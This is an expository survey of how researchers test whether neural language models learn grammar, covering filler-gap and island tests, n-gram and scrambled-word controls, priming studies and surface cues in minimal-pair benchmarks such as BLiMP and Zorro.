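Some phrases, which linguists call islands, do not allow a gap even when "what" comes in the right place. For example, "I know what the student put on the table" is grammatical, but "I know what the teacher laughed after the student put on the table" is not. If a network has learned this restriction, "what" should have little effect on its predictions inside the island.

The effect might also disappear because complicated sentences make the network lose all earlier information. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy tested this with gender. In "The actress got mad after they insulted her performance", "actress" should make "her" more probable than "his", whether or not the pronoun is inside an island. The networks showed this pattern, with "actress" still affecting their predictions in places where the influence of "what" shrank.

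Four networks were each tested on seven types of island, and 24 of the 28 tests showed a significant reduction. Three of the four failures involved gaps inside subjects. The 5-gram model showed no such pattern of reductions. The Google LSTM passed all seven of its tests, more than GPT-2, which was trained on far more text.

The 2018 study found that neither LSTM had learned which prepositional phrases can contain a gap. A gap is acceptable in "I know who the family bought the painting by last year" but not in "I know who the painting by fetched a high price at auction", where the prepositional phrase belongs to the subject. Google's LSTM allowed gaps in both places, and Gulordava's treated both as islands. In 2021 the Google network passed a test for this restriction, but the test no longer included prepositional phrases attached to objects, so a network that wrongly treated every prepositional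 phrase as an island could have passed too.

Chowdhury and Zamparelli reached a more sceptical conclusion from whole-sentence probabilities. Their networks gave low probabilities to sentences that violated islands, but also to comparable yes-or-no questions, which have no gap to misplace. They argued that the networks were reacting to complexity and word order. Wilcox and colleagues replied that some of their own contrasts keep complexity the same. For example, "I know what Alex said that your friend devoured" and "I know what Alex said whether your friend devoured" differ in one word. The Google network gave the "whether" version a significantly lower score, which supports their reply, but the difference narrowly missed significance for Gulordava's network.

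### What the size of an effect adds

Many tests count only how often a model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence. A model that gives the correct verb "are" a probability of 0.5001 and "is" 0.4999 gets full credit, although the difference in surprisal is about 0.0006 bits. In the filler-gap tests of Wilcox, Futrell and Levy, "who" or "what" lowered surprisal after a missing subject by about 4 bits in the Google network, making the following words about 16 times as probable. A difference that large is much less likely to come from a quirk of word choice.

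The size of a surprisal difference can also be compared across constructions. Suppose "what" lowers surprisal by 5 bits outside an island and by 1 bit inside it. Accuracy would be perfect in both places, so accuracy alone would not reveal the island restriction.

A large surprisal difference may not reflect grammar. For example, "Paris" may make "France" a hundred times as probable simply because the words are associated. A few sentences can also produce a large average, whereas accuracy shows how consistent the preference is. In the 2018 tests with longer subjects, 86.4% of the individual filler-gap scores were positive, so the average did not depend on a few items.

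### Grammar scores and perplexity

Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, brought agreement, reflexives, filler-gap dependencies, garden paths and other constructions together in 34 tests, the same number that Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues used in their comparison with reading times. Most items require a model to satisfy several conditions at once. One set follows this pattern:

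- A: The horse raced past the barn fell.
- B: The horse ridden past the barn fell.
- C: The horse that was raced past the barn fell.
- D: The horse that was ridden past the barn fell.

In A, "raced" at first looks like the main verb, so "fell" is unexpected. "Ridden" cannot be the main verb, and neither can "raced" after "that was". A model passes only if the surprisal of "fell" is lower in both B and C than in A, and differs less between C and D than between A and B. It is hard to meet all these conditions through word frequency alone.

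The researchers trained 5-gram models, LSTMs, transformers of the GPT-2 type and two kinds of network with a built-in tendency towards phrase structure, using 1 to 42 million tokens of news text. The 5-gram models never rose appreciably above chance, while every type of neural model did. This result is the broadest support for premise 2. The margin varied greatly, however, with ordinary LSTMs averaging the lowest of the neural models and the largest public version of GPT-2 scoring more than twice as high.

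Perplexity predicted these scores poorly. With the largest training set, the LSTM had a lower perplexity than the recurrent neural network grammar (57 versus 70), but the grammar-based networks did better on the tests. In Marvin and Linzen's study, models with lower perplexity did score higher, with perplexities of 158 for the 5-gram model, 79 for the LSTM and 61 for the LSTM with labels. But that study compared only three models, each with access to more information than the last.

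Changing the type of model also improved grammar scores more than adding training text did. Transformers that Hu, Gauthier and colleagues trained on 14 or 42 million tokens scored about as well as the public GPT-2, which was trained on at least a hundred times as much text. But these transformers split words into pieces using a list taken from the public GPT-2, so they indirectly benefited from its larger corpus. When the researchers used whole words instead, perplexity stayed good but the grammar scores fell sharply.

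### Why matched pairs can reveal grammar

Raw probabilities cannot separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, for reasons that Hu and colleagues made precise in 2025. They assume that a writer starts with a message and usually expresses it grammatically, but occasionally makes an error. The probability of a grammatical sentence is then approximately that of its message:

P(grammatical) ≈ P(message)

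For the ungrammatical version,

P(ungrammatical) ≈ ε × A × P(message)

Here ε is the small chance of an error. A depends on how many different errors were possible and on how likely the writer was to have meant something else that one error would turn into the same words. In logarithms, the difference between the two sentences is

log P(grammatical) − log P(ungrammatical) ≈ −log ε − log A

Comparing the correct and faulty versions of the same message cancels the effect of how common the message is. Suppose a common message has a surprisal of 30 bits, a rare one has 50, and a grammatical error adds 12. The correct and faulty versions then have surprisals of 30 and 42 bits for the common message, and 50 and 62 for the rare one. No single cut-off can separate the correct sentences from the faulty ones, because the faulty version of the common message is more probable than the correct version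 of the rare one. But the difference within each pair is 12 bits.

The cancellation works only if A is about the same from one pair to the next. It fails for "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" because the ungrammatical string is also one error away from "The moon emerges", which people are far more likely to mean than "The moons emerge". This explains how GPT-2 could assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical string even if it had learned agreement.

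Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese, using versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3:

- The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should rise and fall together, since both depend on the message. They did, and the relation was generally weaker in pairs whose meanings were less similar.
- Larger differences in probability should go with larger differences in how acceptable people find the two sentences. This held in both languages, although only the English data clearly showed the relation weakening as the meanings diverged.
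- Without the pairing, probabilities should separate the sentences poorly. Even with corrections for length and word frequency, the chance that a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one was at most 75%, where guessing gives 50%.

Leivada and colleagues had argued that people can judge a sentence without seeing its partner, so a model that needs the comparison must differ from people. The third result answers part of this argument. Any model that tracks what people are likely to say will give some ungrammatical sentences high probabilities, whatever it has learned about grammar, so an overlap between the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences is not evidence that the model hasn't learned grammar.

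However, the theory doesn't establish what a model has learned. A bigram model trained on text that often contains "keys are" and never "keys is" will also assign lower surprisal to the grammatical member of a pair. Matching the sentences in a pair removes the influence of the message, but it doesn't show whether the remaining difference in surprisal comes from word pairs, categories or phrases.

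### Scores on recent tests

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports that minimal pairs remain the most common way to test a language model's grammar, and that researchers still disagree about whether these pairs measure real syntactic ability. BLiMP, one of the most widely used collections, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. People agree with its labels 96.4% of the time, according to *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026).

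In the 2025 study by Hu and colleagues, GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B both chose the grammatical sentence in about 80% of standard pairs. Llama has more than 500 times as many parameters, so size alone seems to have made little difference to the overall score. The pairs included many deliberately implausible sentences, however, and neither model is a frontier model as of late 2026.

Model size matters more for some unusual constructions. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) tested 36 models on phrases such as "let alone", "much less" and "not to mention". Larger models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between size and score.

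Other new tests make guessing harder or use rarer structures. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026) requires a model to give the correct form of a noun a higher probability than two incorrect forms, which lowers chance accuracy from a half to a third. PoSH-Bench (2026) focuses on constructions that linguists cite in arguments about inborn grammar, such as the shortening of "want to" to "wanna", which English allows in some questions but not in others.

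## What an n-gram control can rule out

In the filler-gap tests, the LSTMs had large positive scores and the 5-gram model scored exactly zero. Wilcox and colleagues took the zero as a sign that the 5-gram model "has no representation of the filler–gap dependency". That is true, but for many of their sentences, the design guaranteed a zero whatever text the 5-gram model had been trained on.

### Zero by construction

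Consider the surprisal that a 5-gram model gives "are" after these two openings:

- The keys to the old wooden cabinet …
- The key to the old wooden cabinet …

The last four words are "the old wooden cabinet" in both, so the model uses the same probability in both:

difference in surprisal = −log₂ P(are | the old wooden cabinet) + log₂ P(are | the old wooden cabinet) = 0

For any n, if two conditions share the last n−1 words before the critical word, an n-gram model must give that word the same surprisal in both. More training text might change the word's probability, but it would change it equally in both conditions.

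Suppose a recurrent network gives "are" a surprisal of 3 bits after the opening with "keys" and 7 bits after the one with "key". The openings are otherwise identical, so the network's state must have kept some information about a word six places back, which proves that the network has a longer memory than the 5-gram model. That information might be the number of the subject, but it might also be the number of the first noun, or an association between "keys" and "are" that works at any distance.

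Running the 5-gram model does not strengthen the inference about memory, because counting the words is enough to show that the model must fail.

A positive filler-gap score has the same weakness. A model could get one by storing only whether "what" has occurred in the sentence. If it has, the model might lower the probability of an article after a verb from 0.4 to 0.2 and raise the probability of a preposition from 0.05 to 0.4. The article becomes 1 bit more surprising and the preposition 3 bits less surprising, so the filler-gap score is 1 − (−3) = 4 bits. If "what" is more than four words back, a 5-gram model scores zero on the same sentences, so this model beats it without representing clauses or phrases.

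### When the relevant word is inside the window

An n-gram model can also fail when the relevant word is within its context window. In "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", "what" is one of the four words before "at", but Wilcox and colleagues found no filler-gap effect in the 5-gram model for sentences of this kind. The likely reason is sparse counts. If neither "what the lion devoured" nor "that the lion devoured" occurred in the training text, the model backs off to "the lion devoured" in both cases, which again removes the difference between them.

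Marvin and Linzen give a clearer example with pairs such as "The senator smiles and laughs" and "The senator smiles and laugh". They pointed out that a trigram model could in principle solve these, because "smiles and laughs" is probably the more common sequence, but their 5-gram model chose correctly only 51% of the time. A model that counted sequences of word categories would only need to learn that a singular verb followed by "and" usually comes before another singular verb.

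An n-gram model may score at chance because the relevant word lies outside its window or because the model has no counts for the sequence. Success requires a longer memory only in the first case.

### Scoring whole sentences

The zero result applies to the surprisal of one word in two contexts. Marvin and Linzen instead compared the probabilities of two whole sentences, and even an n-gram model usually gives two sentences different probabilities. If two sentences differ in one word, a 5-gram model can assign different probabilities to that word and to each of the next four.

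A 5-gram model cannot do better than chance in Marvin and Linzen's agreement tests. In both "The farmer that the parents love swims" and "The farmers that the parents love swim", the four words before the last verb are "that the parents love". The model therefore gives the higher probability to the same verb form in both sentences, and must be right about one and wrong about the other. The tests include every combination of singular and plural nouns, so the model's accuracy on these sentences has to be 50%.

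This balance is lost when the two sentences in a pair differ near the beginning. In the tests with "ever", for example, common word pairs such as "that the" moved the 5-gram model's score away from 50%. The paired sentences also differ in meaning, and Hu and colleagues warn that such loose matching can make a model's grammar look worse than it is.

If an n-gram model scores well above or below chance on a test, local word frequencies favour one answer, and a neural network may be using the same frequencies. A score at chance is weaker evidence that the test is free of such cues, because a different n-gram model might detect them.

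An n-gram model can do badly on a task because of how it divides up text, which has little to do with whether the task requires phrase structure. In *BLiMPPI* (2026), a collection of minimal pairs in many languages for words like "ever", n-gram models averaged 63.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Turkish, one of the languages, expresses negation inside the verb, so a model that counts whole words has trouble detecting it.

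### Other advantages of a neural network

A neural network can beat an n-gram model in several ways without using hierarchical structure, and each calls for its own control:

| Possible advantage | Control that tests it | If the control does as well |
|---|---|---|
| Better estimates for rare sequences | A network with the same training text, limited to the same few preceding words | Neither structure nor a longer memory is needed |
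| Similarity between words | An n-gram model over word categories | Short sequences of categories are enough |
| Associations between distant words | A network that receives the words in scrambled order | Word order is unnecessary, and so is any structure that depends on it |
| Memory for one earlier word or category | A hand-written linear rule, such as "agree with the first noun" | Phrases are unnecessary for these sentences |

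All these comparisons require, at minimum, that the n-gram and neural models be trained on the same text. Marvin and Linzen met this condition. In the 2018 filler-gap study, the 5-gram model and Google's LSTM were trained on the same billion words, but the other LSTM was trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia.

Even with the same training text, a neural network may learn more from each example than an n-gram model does. Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio (2017), in *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation*, separated this advantage from longer memory by training LSTMs that could use only the last few words. These networks have the same information as an n-gram model but estimate the probabilities differently. The table shows perplexities for a small corpus and a large one. Only figures in the same column are comparable.

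| Model | One million words | One billion words |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram model | 143 | 68 |
| LSTM limited to 4 preceding words | 106 | 70 |
| LSTM limited to 8 preceding words | 93 | 54 |
| LSTM limited to 12 preceding words | 90 | 49 |
| LSTM with the whole sentence so far | 95 | 48 |

On the small corpus, the LSTM with a four-word limit was far better than the 5-gram model, achieving almost three-quarters of the full LSTM's improvement in average surprisal. Only 8.6% of the five-word sequences in the test text had occurred in training, so the 5-gram model usually had to back off to shorter ones. Extending the counts to nine-word sequences did not help.

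The LSTM with the four-word limit had an advantage over the 5-gram model with less data, but with a billion words it did slightly worse. All of the full LSTM's improvement then came from longer contexts. A neural model can therefore beat a 5-gram model by using scarce data better in one study and by using longer contexts in another.

Chelba and colleagues concluded that LSTMs use about 9 to 13 words of context. But this figure is an average over ordinary text, so a network that tracked a subject across 20 words in rare sentences would have almost the same perplexity as one that did not.

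The other controls have limits too. A category n-gram model cannot connect "what" with a gap ten words later, and a network with scrambled input cannot learn which category follows which. If both fail where an ordinary network succeeds, the network may be using hierarchical structure, or it may be combining distant associations with short category sequences. A hand-written rule can combine the two, but it tests only the combination its writer thought of. Chaves argued in *What Don't RNN Language Models Learn About Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2020) that the networks in the filler-gap studies had more likely learned surface regularities of some kind, a possibility that a result of zero from a 5-gram model cannot rule out.

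### A priming test

People tend to expect a sentence structure they have recently encountered, an effect psychologists call syntactic priming. After several sentences like "The boy threw the ball to the dog", readers find "The lawyer sent the letter to the client" more predictable than "The lawyer sent the client the letter". In *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) applied this idea to recurrent networks. They further trained a trained network on 20 sentences of one type and measured how much its surprisal fell on 50 new sentences. They reasoned that if training on one type lowers surprisal on another, the network must represent the two types similarly.

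They used seven types, which follow these patterns:

- Object relative clause: The plan that the mayor praised divided the town.
- Reduced object relative clause: The plan the mayor praised divided the town.
- Passive relative clause: The plan that was praised by the mayor divided the town.
- Reduced passive relative clause: The plan praised by the mayor divided the town.
- Subject relative clause: The mayor that praised the plan visited the town.
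- Plausible coordination: The mayor praised the plan and visited the town.
- Implausible coordination: The plan praised the mayor and divided the town.

Prasad and colleagues generated the sentences from templates, using nearly the same nouns and verbs in all seven versions. The 20 practice sentences and the 50 test sentences shared only function words, such as "that" and "by", and some modifiers. They also varied whether the nouns were singular or plural and added optional adjectives and adverbs, so that a network could not succeed by learning, for instance, that every sentence has nine words.

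The study tested 75 LSTMs, covering every combination of five network sizes, three amounts of training text from 2 to 20 million words, and five samples for each amount. Surprisal can fall further on sentence types that are initially very surprising, so the study used a regression to remove the effect of initial surprisal.

For all seven types, practice helped more with new sentences of the same type than with sentences of other types. Practice with one kind of relative clause also helped more with other relative clauses than with coordination. This was the most interesting result because the five kinds of relative clause have no word in common. They share a gap, such as the one after "praised" in "the plan that the mayor praised". The networks also grouped passive clauses together and reduced clauses together. Prasad and colleagues concluded that the networks organised these sentences hierarchically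 and tracked their abstract properties.

Their own control had already weakened part of this conclusion. They gave the same practice to networks with no previous training, whose only knowledge of English came from 20 sentences. For each class of sentences, they divided the benefit of practice within the class by the benefit outside it. If training on English had taught the original networks something about the class, this ratio should have been higher for them than for the untrained networks.

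The ratio was higher in trained networks than in untrained ones for sentences with the same type of relative clause, and for sentences whose relative clauses were both reduced or both unreduced. But untrained networks did just as well for relative clauses in general, so Prasad and colleagues found no evidence of abstraction for this class, the most abstract one. They suggest that the untrained networks were using the word "and", which occurs in every coordination sentence and in none of the others. The ratios also fell as the amount of training text increased, and networks that grouped object relative clauses more closely with other relative clauses were no better at subject-verb agreement.

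### An n-gram model passes the test

In *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, Kodner and Gupta (2020) repeated the test with models that had no access to the relevant structure. The first was an n-gram model that used sequences of up to four words.

An n-gram model could pass even though the practice and test sentences have different nouns and verbs, because they share function words. Suppose "that" occurs 100 times in a bigram model's training text, 20 times before "the" and once before "managed". Practice with 20 object relative clauses adds 20 cases of "that the". The probability of "the" after "that" rises from 20/100 to 40/120, so its surprisal falls by 0.74 bits. The probability of "managed" after "that" drops from 1/100 to 1/120, so its surprisal rises by 0.26 bits. The model now predicts new object relative clauses better, because they often contain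 "that the", and predicts subject relative clauses such as "the mayor that managed the plan" worse.

If the original counts were 100 times larger, the same practice would lower the surprisal of "the" by only about 0.01 bits. An n-gram model gives recent sentences no extra weight, so Kodner and Gupta trained 20 models on small samples of text, where 20 sentences could make a measurable difference.

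Practice on one type helped the n-gram models more with that type than with other types in six of the seven cases. The exception was the passive relative clause with "that", where the effect was reversed and statistically significant. For implausible coordination, the effect was in the original direction but not significant. The n-gram models therefore reproduced the original effect in both direction and significance for five types.

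Matching the practice and test sentences had small but significant effects. The average benefit was 0.610 when they matched in both passivity and reduction, and 0.572 when they matched in neither. Practice with coordination helped more with coordination than with relative clauses, but the reverse effect was not significant.

For the second control, Kodner and Gupta used the original LSTMs but scrambled the words of each practice sentence. They might give a network "mayor the that plan praised the town divided the" and then test it on normal sentences. Scrambling destroys phrases and word order but keeps the words, including "that", "was" and "by". It also keeps any similarity of meaning between the practice and test sentences, which could arise because Prasad and colleagues chose mostly plausible combinations of words.

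For six of the seven types, scrambled practice also helped more with sentences of the same type than with others. The exception this time was plausible coordination. The two controls had complementary strengths. Scrambled practice had its largest relative effect on the passive clauses where the n-gram models had failed, and practice with relative clauses helped more with relative clauses than with coordination. Matching had a larger effect than in the n-gram models. The average was 0.65 for sentences that matched in both respects and 0.43 for sentences that matched in neither.

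Kodner and Gupta suspect that the original LSTMs combined local word order with similarity between words. They argue that templates make this easy, because sentences from a template are much more alike than sentences in ordinary text.

### Whether the size of the effect matters

Both controls had smaller effects than the LSTMs with normal practice sentences. In *Filler-gaps that neural networks fail to generalize*, Bhattacharya and van Schijndel (2020) accept that models without syntax can produce a similar pattern, but reply that the effects are much larger in the LSTMs. They conclude that the method is sound as long as researchers compare the results with reasonable baseline models. Van Schijndel also co-wrote the original study.

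Kodner and Gupta had already pointed out that Prasad and colleagues never said how large an effect must be to count as evidence of syntax. Prasad and colleagues looked for a significant difference in the right direction, and by that criterion they could have drawn the same conclusion from the results of the controls.

The answer is fair to the original study, but it doesn't show that the size of the effect is irrelevant. Deciding which effect sizes to compare is difficult because an n-gram model changes slowly, with each new sentence adding only one to its counts, while a network's adjustments depend on settings that the researchers choose. A larger effect in the network could mean only that it learns faster from 20 sentences.

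Comparing the same LSTMs after normal and scrambled practice avoids this problem, and the larger effect of normal practice shows that word order mattered. But scrambling removes linear patterns such as "that the" along with phrase structure, so the extra effect could come from either. The scrambled control is also not fully independent of grammar, because only the practice sentences lacked structure and the networks had already learned from millions of words of normal English. The result therefore shows that the test does not require structure in the practice sentences, but not that a network trained only on scrambled text would pass.

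Bhattacharya and van Schijndel then used scrambled practice as a baseline. They gave five LSTMs 15 practice sentences with filler-gap dependencies and tested them on 25 others. Practice with acceptable sentences such as "Who is it probable that Bill likes?" lowered surprisal on unacceptable ones such as "What did you go home because you needed to do?", and vice versa. Both effects were larger than those of scrambled practice. They took this as evidence that the networks have a general representation of filler-gap dependencies, shared across constructions.

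This baseline is much better than none because it removes the effect of repeating "what" and "who". But many of the sentences, acceptable or not, also begin with a question word, an auxiliary verb such as "did", and a subject. Scrambling breaks up that sequence too, so the networks may have learned from practice to predict questions in general. A stricter baseline would keep the opening of each question and remove only the gap.

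The same experiment found no evidence that the networks had learned four deeper constraints that linguists have proposed for these constructions. For two of the constraints, training the networks on sentences that obeyed the constraint helped them more with sentences that violated it than with other sentences that obeyed it.

Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, changed the measurement itself. They found that the relation between initial surprisal and the benefit of practice was not a straight line, as the correction by Prasad and colleagues had assumed. Their own measure keeps the test sentence fixed and changes only the sentence before it:

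priming effect = log P(target | prime with the same structure) − log P(target | prime with the other structure)

For the target "The guest threw the pot to the lady", the two primes could be "A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker" and "A teacher cooked a worker a chicken". The primes have the same meaning and nearly the same words. Neither shares a word with the target, so a model that repeats particular words would get little help from the first prime.

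Transformers still showed priming in this test, and more of it when the sentences were similar in meaning. This is better evidence of abstraction than the original study provided. However, Sinclair and colleagues deliberately define "structural" to include the order of word categories. In the example, the matching prime and the target both follow the order article, noun, verb, article, noun, preposition, article, noun. A model could show priming by storing that sequence, although one of their later experiments suggests that the transformers may also use some hierarchical information.

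### How much simple statistics explain

Controls can also be applied to a model's predictions on ordinary text. Michaelov and colleagues tested how well three simple factors could account for the probability that a neural model gives each word:

log P(word | context) ≈ *a* + *b* × log frequency + *c* × log 5-gram probability + *d* × similarity

The last factor measures how close the word's meaning is to the context. A separate program represents each word as a list of numbers, and the factor compares the word's list with the average of the earlier words' lists. This average ignores word order, so it can reflect the connection between "Paris" and "France" at any distance, but not which word is the subject. None of the three factors uses phrases or grammatical categories.

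The study covered more than 1,400 saved copies of models from different stages of training. Most were transformers, with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. To compare designs, the researchers also trained 18 small models on the same text in the same order. Six were transformers, six used Mamba and six used RWKV, a modern recurrent network. The test words came from ordinary web sentences that did not occur in any model's training text.

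Early in training, when the influence of word frequency was greatest, the three factors explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in the models' log probabilities. The figure then fell as the models relied less on frequency and more on longer sequences. But after the first few steps of training, it never dropped below 50% for any model. Calculating the n-gram counts from a different corpus or checking the regression on new words made little difference.

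The three designs also behaved alike. From the 80th training step onwards, the correlation between any two of the 18 small models was at least 0.93, even when one was a transformer and the other a recurrent network. The main limitation is that the Mamba and RWKV models had only about 150 million parameters and trained on about two billion tokens, so larger ones might develop differently.

These results make good prediction weaker evidence that a model has learned grammar. If frequency, short sequences and similarity of meaning can account for most of what a model does on ordinary text, a learner that doesn't represent phrases could do most of it too. The fit between these three factors and model behavior fell furthest in the largest transformers late in training, while those models were improving on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues infer that these models were using more complex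 cues by then.

It would be a mistake, however, to read 98% as meaning that only 2% of a model's knowledge could be grammar. Explained variance depends on how often something matters as well as how much. Suppose surprisal has a variance of 16 across ordinary words, which means a standard deviation of 4 bits. Suppose also that one word in a thousand is a verb for which the model needs a hierarchical rule, and that the rule changes surprisal there by 5 bits, or a factor of 32 in probability. The rule's contribution to the variance is about

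0.001 × 5² = 0.025

which is less than 0.2% of the total. A model could have a strong and reliable rule for these verbs, and the regression would still explain more than 99% of the variance.

The part of a neural model's predictions that 5-gram counts explain may include some grammar. People follow grammatical rules when they write, so the counts reflect many of those rules within a short window. A model that predicted "is" after "the key" by identifying the subject would agree closely with one that had counted "the key is", and the regression cannot distinguish them when both are right. The unexplained part does not measure grammar alone, since it also includes factual knowledge, the topic of the text and sequences longer than five words.

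In the matched openings "The keys to the old wooden cabinet" and "The key to the old wooden cabinet", the next word "are" has the same frequency and the same 5-gram probability. Only the similarity factor can differ, and replacing one of seven context words with its singular form would normally change the average very little. The three factors therefore predict almost no difference in surprisal. If a network shows a difference of 4 bits, they explain hardly any of it, even if they explain the network's predictions on web text well.

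## How the choice of test sentences changes the result

An n-gram model has to fail when the relevant word lies outside its window. But a model that looks back only one word can pass a test that seems to require knowledge of phrases if the test sentences happen to contain the right pair of words.

### A bigram model that gets questions right

English speakers turn "The man who is hungry is ordering dinner" into a question by moving the second "is" to the front, to form "Is the man who is hungry ordering dinner?" Moving the first "is" gives the ungrammatical "Is the man who hungry is ordering dinner?" The linear rule "move the first 'is'" fails, while the hierarchical rule "move the 'is' of the main clause" works. Linguists who argue for inborn grammar often use this example because children rarely hear such questions but still learn to form them.

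Reali and Christiansen (2005), in *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus*, trained a bigram model on 10,705 utterances that adults had spoken to children aged 13 to 21 months. None of the utterances was a question of this type. They then gave the model 100 pairs of questions like the two above, all built from one template, and it assigned the higher probability to the grammatical question in 96 pairs. They concluded that speech to children contains enough indirect evidence to distinguish the correct form from the incorrect one. A longer context did not help in an earlier version of the experiment, *Reappraising Poverty of Stimulus Argument*, where the bigram model scored 95% and a trigram model 92%.

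Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, repeated the test with their own sentences and 9,643 utterances from the same recordings. Their bigram model chose correctly 87% of the time. They then looked for the word pairs responsible, using examples such as these:

- Is the little boy who is crying hurt?
- *Is the little boy who crying is hurt?

The first question contains the pairs "who is", "is crying" and "crying hurt", and the second contains "who crying", "crying is" and "is hurt". All the other pairs are the same. The model calculated a word's probability by averaging its probability after the previous word with its overall frequency. Neither "is crying" nor "who crying" occurred in the training text, so "crying" gets the same probability in both questions, based only on its overall frequency. "Hurt" gets the same probability in both for the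 same reason. The only difference is between "who is" and "crying is". Only "who is" occurred in training, which makes "is" about 19 times as probable after "who" as after "crying", so the model gives the grammatical question a higher probability.

The template put "who is" or "that is" in every grammatical question. Kam and colleagues traced 80 of their model's 87 successes to these two word pairs, which occurred 35 times in the training text, in sentences like "Who is in there?" and "That is a rose," but never in a relative clause. The model succeeded because English happens to use the same words to ask questions, to point at things and to introduce relative clauses.

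The researchers changed the sentences to test this explanation. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the model gave a higher probability to the correct question, to the wrong one, or to neither.

| Test | Example of a correct question | Correct | Wrong | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original type | Is the lady who is there eating? | 87 | 13 | 0 |
| Relative "who" and "that" relabelled as separate words | Is the lady who-rel is there eating? | 18 | 36 | 46 |
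| Relative "who" and "that" replaced by "the" | Is the lady the is there eating? | 18 | 37 | 45 |
| Object missing from the relative clause | Is the wagon your sister is pushing red? | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| "Does" instead of "is" | Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie? | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| Dutch, with the main verb moved | Wil de baby die op de nieuwe stoel zit een koekje? | 32.5 | 55 | 12.5 |

Relabelling the relative pronouns makes English more like Finnish or Hebrew, where relative pronouns do not look like any other word. Replacing them with "the" makes it more like German, where articles and relative pronouns overlap. The researchers made both changes in the training text as well as the test. The Dutch question means "Does the baby that is sitting on the new chair want a cookie?" For this test, the researchers trained a new model on Dutch speech to children.

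The bigram model was trained on a small amount of speech to very young children, but larger collections of speech to older children improved its results only modestly in a follow-up that Kam published in 2007. Reali and Christiansen also reported success with a simple recurrent network, but they tested it on the original type of question. A bigram model can pass that test, so the network's success is not evidence that it had learned to move the "is" of the main clause.

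*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* reports that, in a recent test, GPT-2 models trained on 10 to 50 million words hardly exceeded chance on the question-formation tasks in PoSH-Bench. The bigram model scored higher on different test sentences because they contained a cue it could use, not because it is better at grammar than GPT-2.

### Regularities that templates create

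Sentences from one template have essentially the same structure, so a model can judge a whole set of them by a single cue. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) examines how much this matters in two collections of minimal pairs, BLiMP and Zorro. BLiMP (Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) covers 12 areas of grammar. Zorro has 23 sets of 2,000 pairs and a vocabulary suited to models trained on speech to children.

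Huebner and colleagues created Zorro in 2021 to test BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on about five million words of child-directed speech. BabyBERTa learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides, so it is not quite a language model in the sense used so far, but it can still score whole sentences.

Six of BLiMP's sets test subject-verb agreement. In four of them, the subject is right next to the verb, so word pairs could be enough. The other two have an attractor in between. Averaging the scores that Vázquez Martínez and colleagues report for each group gives these percentages:

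| Model | Subject next to verb | Attractor in between |
|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa | 66 | 32 |
| 5-gram model over words | 44 | 27 |
| 5-gram model over categories | 53 | 26 |

BabyBERTa's scores on the separate sets suggest that it had learned some agreement between neighbouring words. When there was an attractor, it was usually wrong, as a model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun would be. Its average over all six sets is 55%, which on its own looks like little more than guessing. That average also depends on the mix of sets, so the same model would get a different average on four easy sets and two hard ones than on three of each.

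The stronger neural models tested in BLiMP also did better when the subject was next to the verb, by as much as 20.5 percentage points. They did much better than a 5-gram model on the two sets with attractors, so they must have learned some connection between distant words. But the subject is always the first noun in those sets, so a model could get every answer right by making the verb agree with the first noun, without identifying the subject.

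Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained their 5-gram models on the same child-directed speech used to train BabyBERTa. They also wrote a simple rule for each set, based on word order, spelling or sentence length. The table gives the average percentage of correct choices.

| Model or rule | Zorro | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa | 79 | 61 |
| 5-gram model over words | 63 | 51 |
| 5-gram model over categories | 58 | 38 |
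| Hand-written rules | 94 | 84 |

BabyBERTa has a higher average than either 5-gram model, but at least one of them beat it in 11 of Zorro's 23 sets and 23 of BLiMP's 67. In Zorro's questions about subjects, for example, the word model scored 88% and BabyBERTa 76%. But when a prepositional phrase came between subject and verb, both 5-gram models scored exactly 50% and BabyBERTa 73%. So whether premise 2 is true of BabyBERTa depends on which sets a researcher includes.

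The category model is better than its 38% score on BLiMP suggests. "Himself" and "herself" belong to the same category, so the model presumably gave both sentences the same probability in many pairs that differ only in gender. BLiMP counts these ties as errors because it requires the correct sentence to have a higher probability. The category model scored 2% on Zorro's gender test, where guessing would have given about 50%.

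The researchers also counted a sentence pair as solved if either of the two 5-gram models got it right. By this measure, the models together scored 83% on Zorro, more than BabyBERTa. The researchers take this as a further sign that the sentences contain surface cues, though they acknowledge that the comparison with BabyBERTa is unfair. The score is weak evidence of such cues, because two models guessing independently would both be wrong only a quarter of the time and so would score 75%.

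### What a hand-written rule can show

Some of the rules are crude. In one of Zorro's tests of islands, the correct sentence in all 2,000 pairs is the one whose third-last word is "the". In another set, it is always the one that contains "more" or "fewer". In one of BLiMP's sets on reflexives such as "himself", the shorter sentence is always correct. Rules like these scored perfectly on 14 of Zorro's sets and about a fifth of BLiMP's.

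However, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote the rules after seeing the correct answers, and they wrote a different one for almost every problem. A language model learns from ordinary text without the test's answers, so there is no reason to expect it to prefer sentences in which "the" is the third-last word. The rules prove that someone could pass the test without knowing any grammar, but most of them explain poorly how a network passes it. The researchers do not claim that language models use them.

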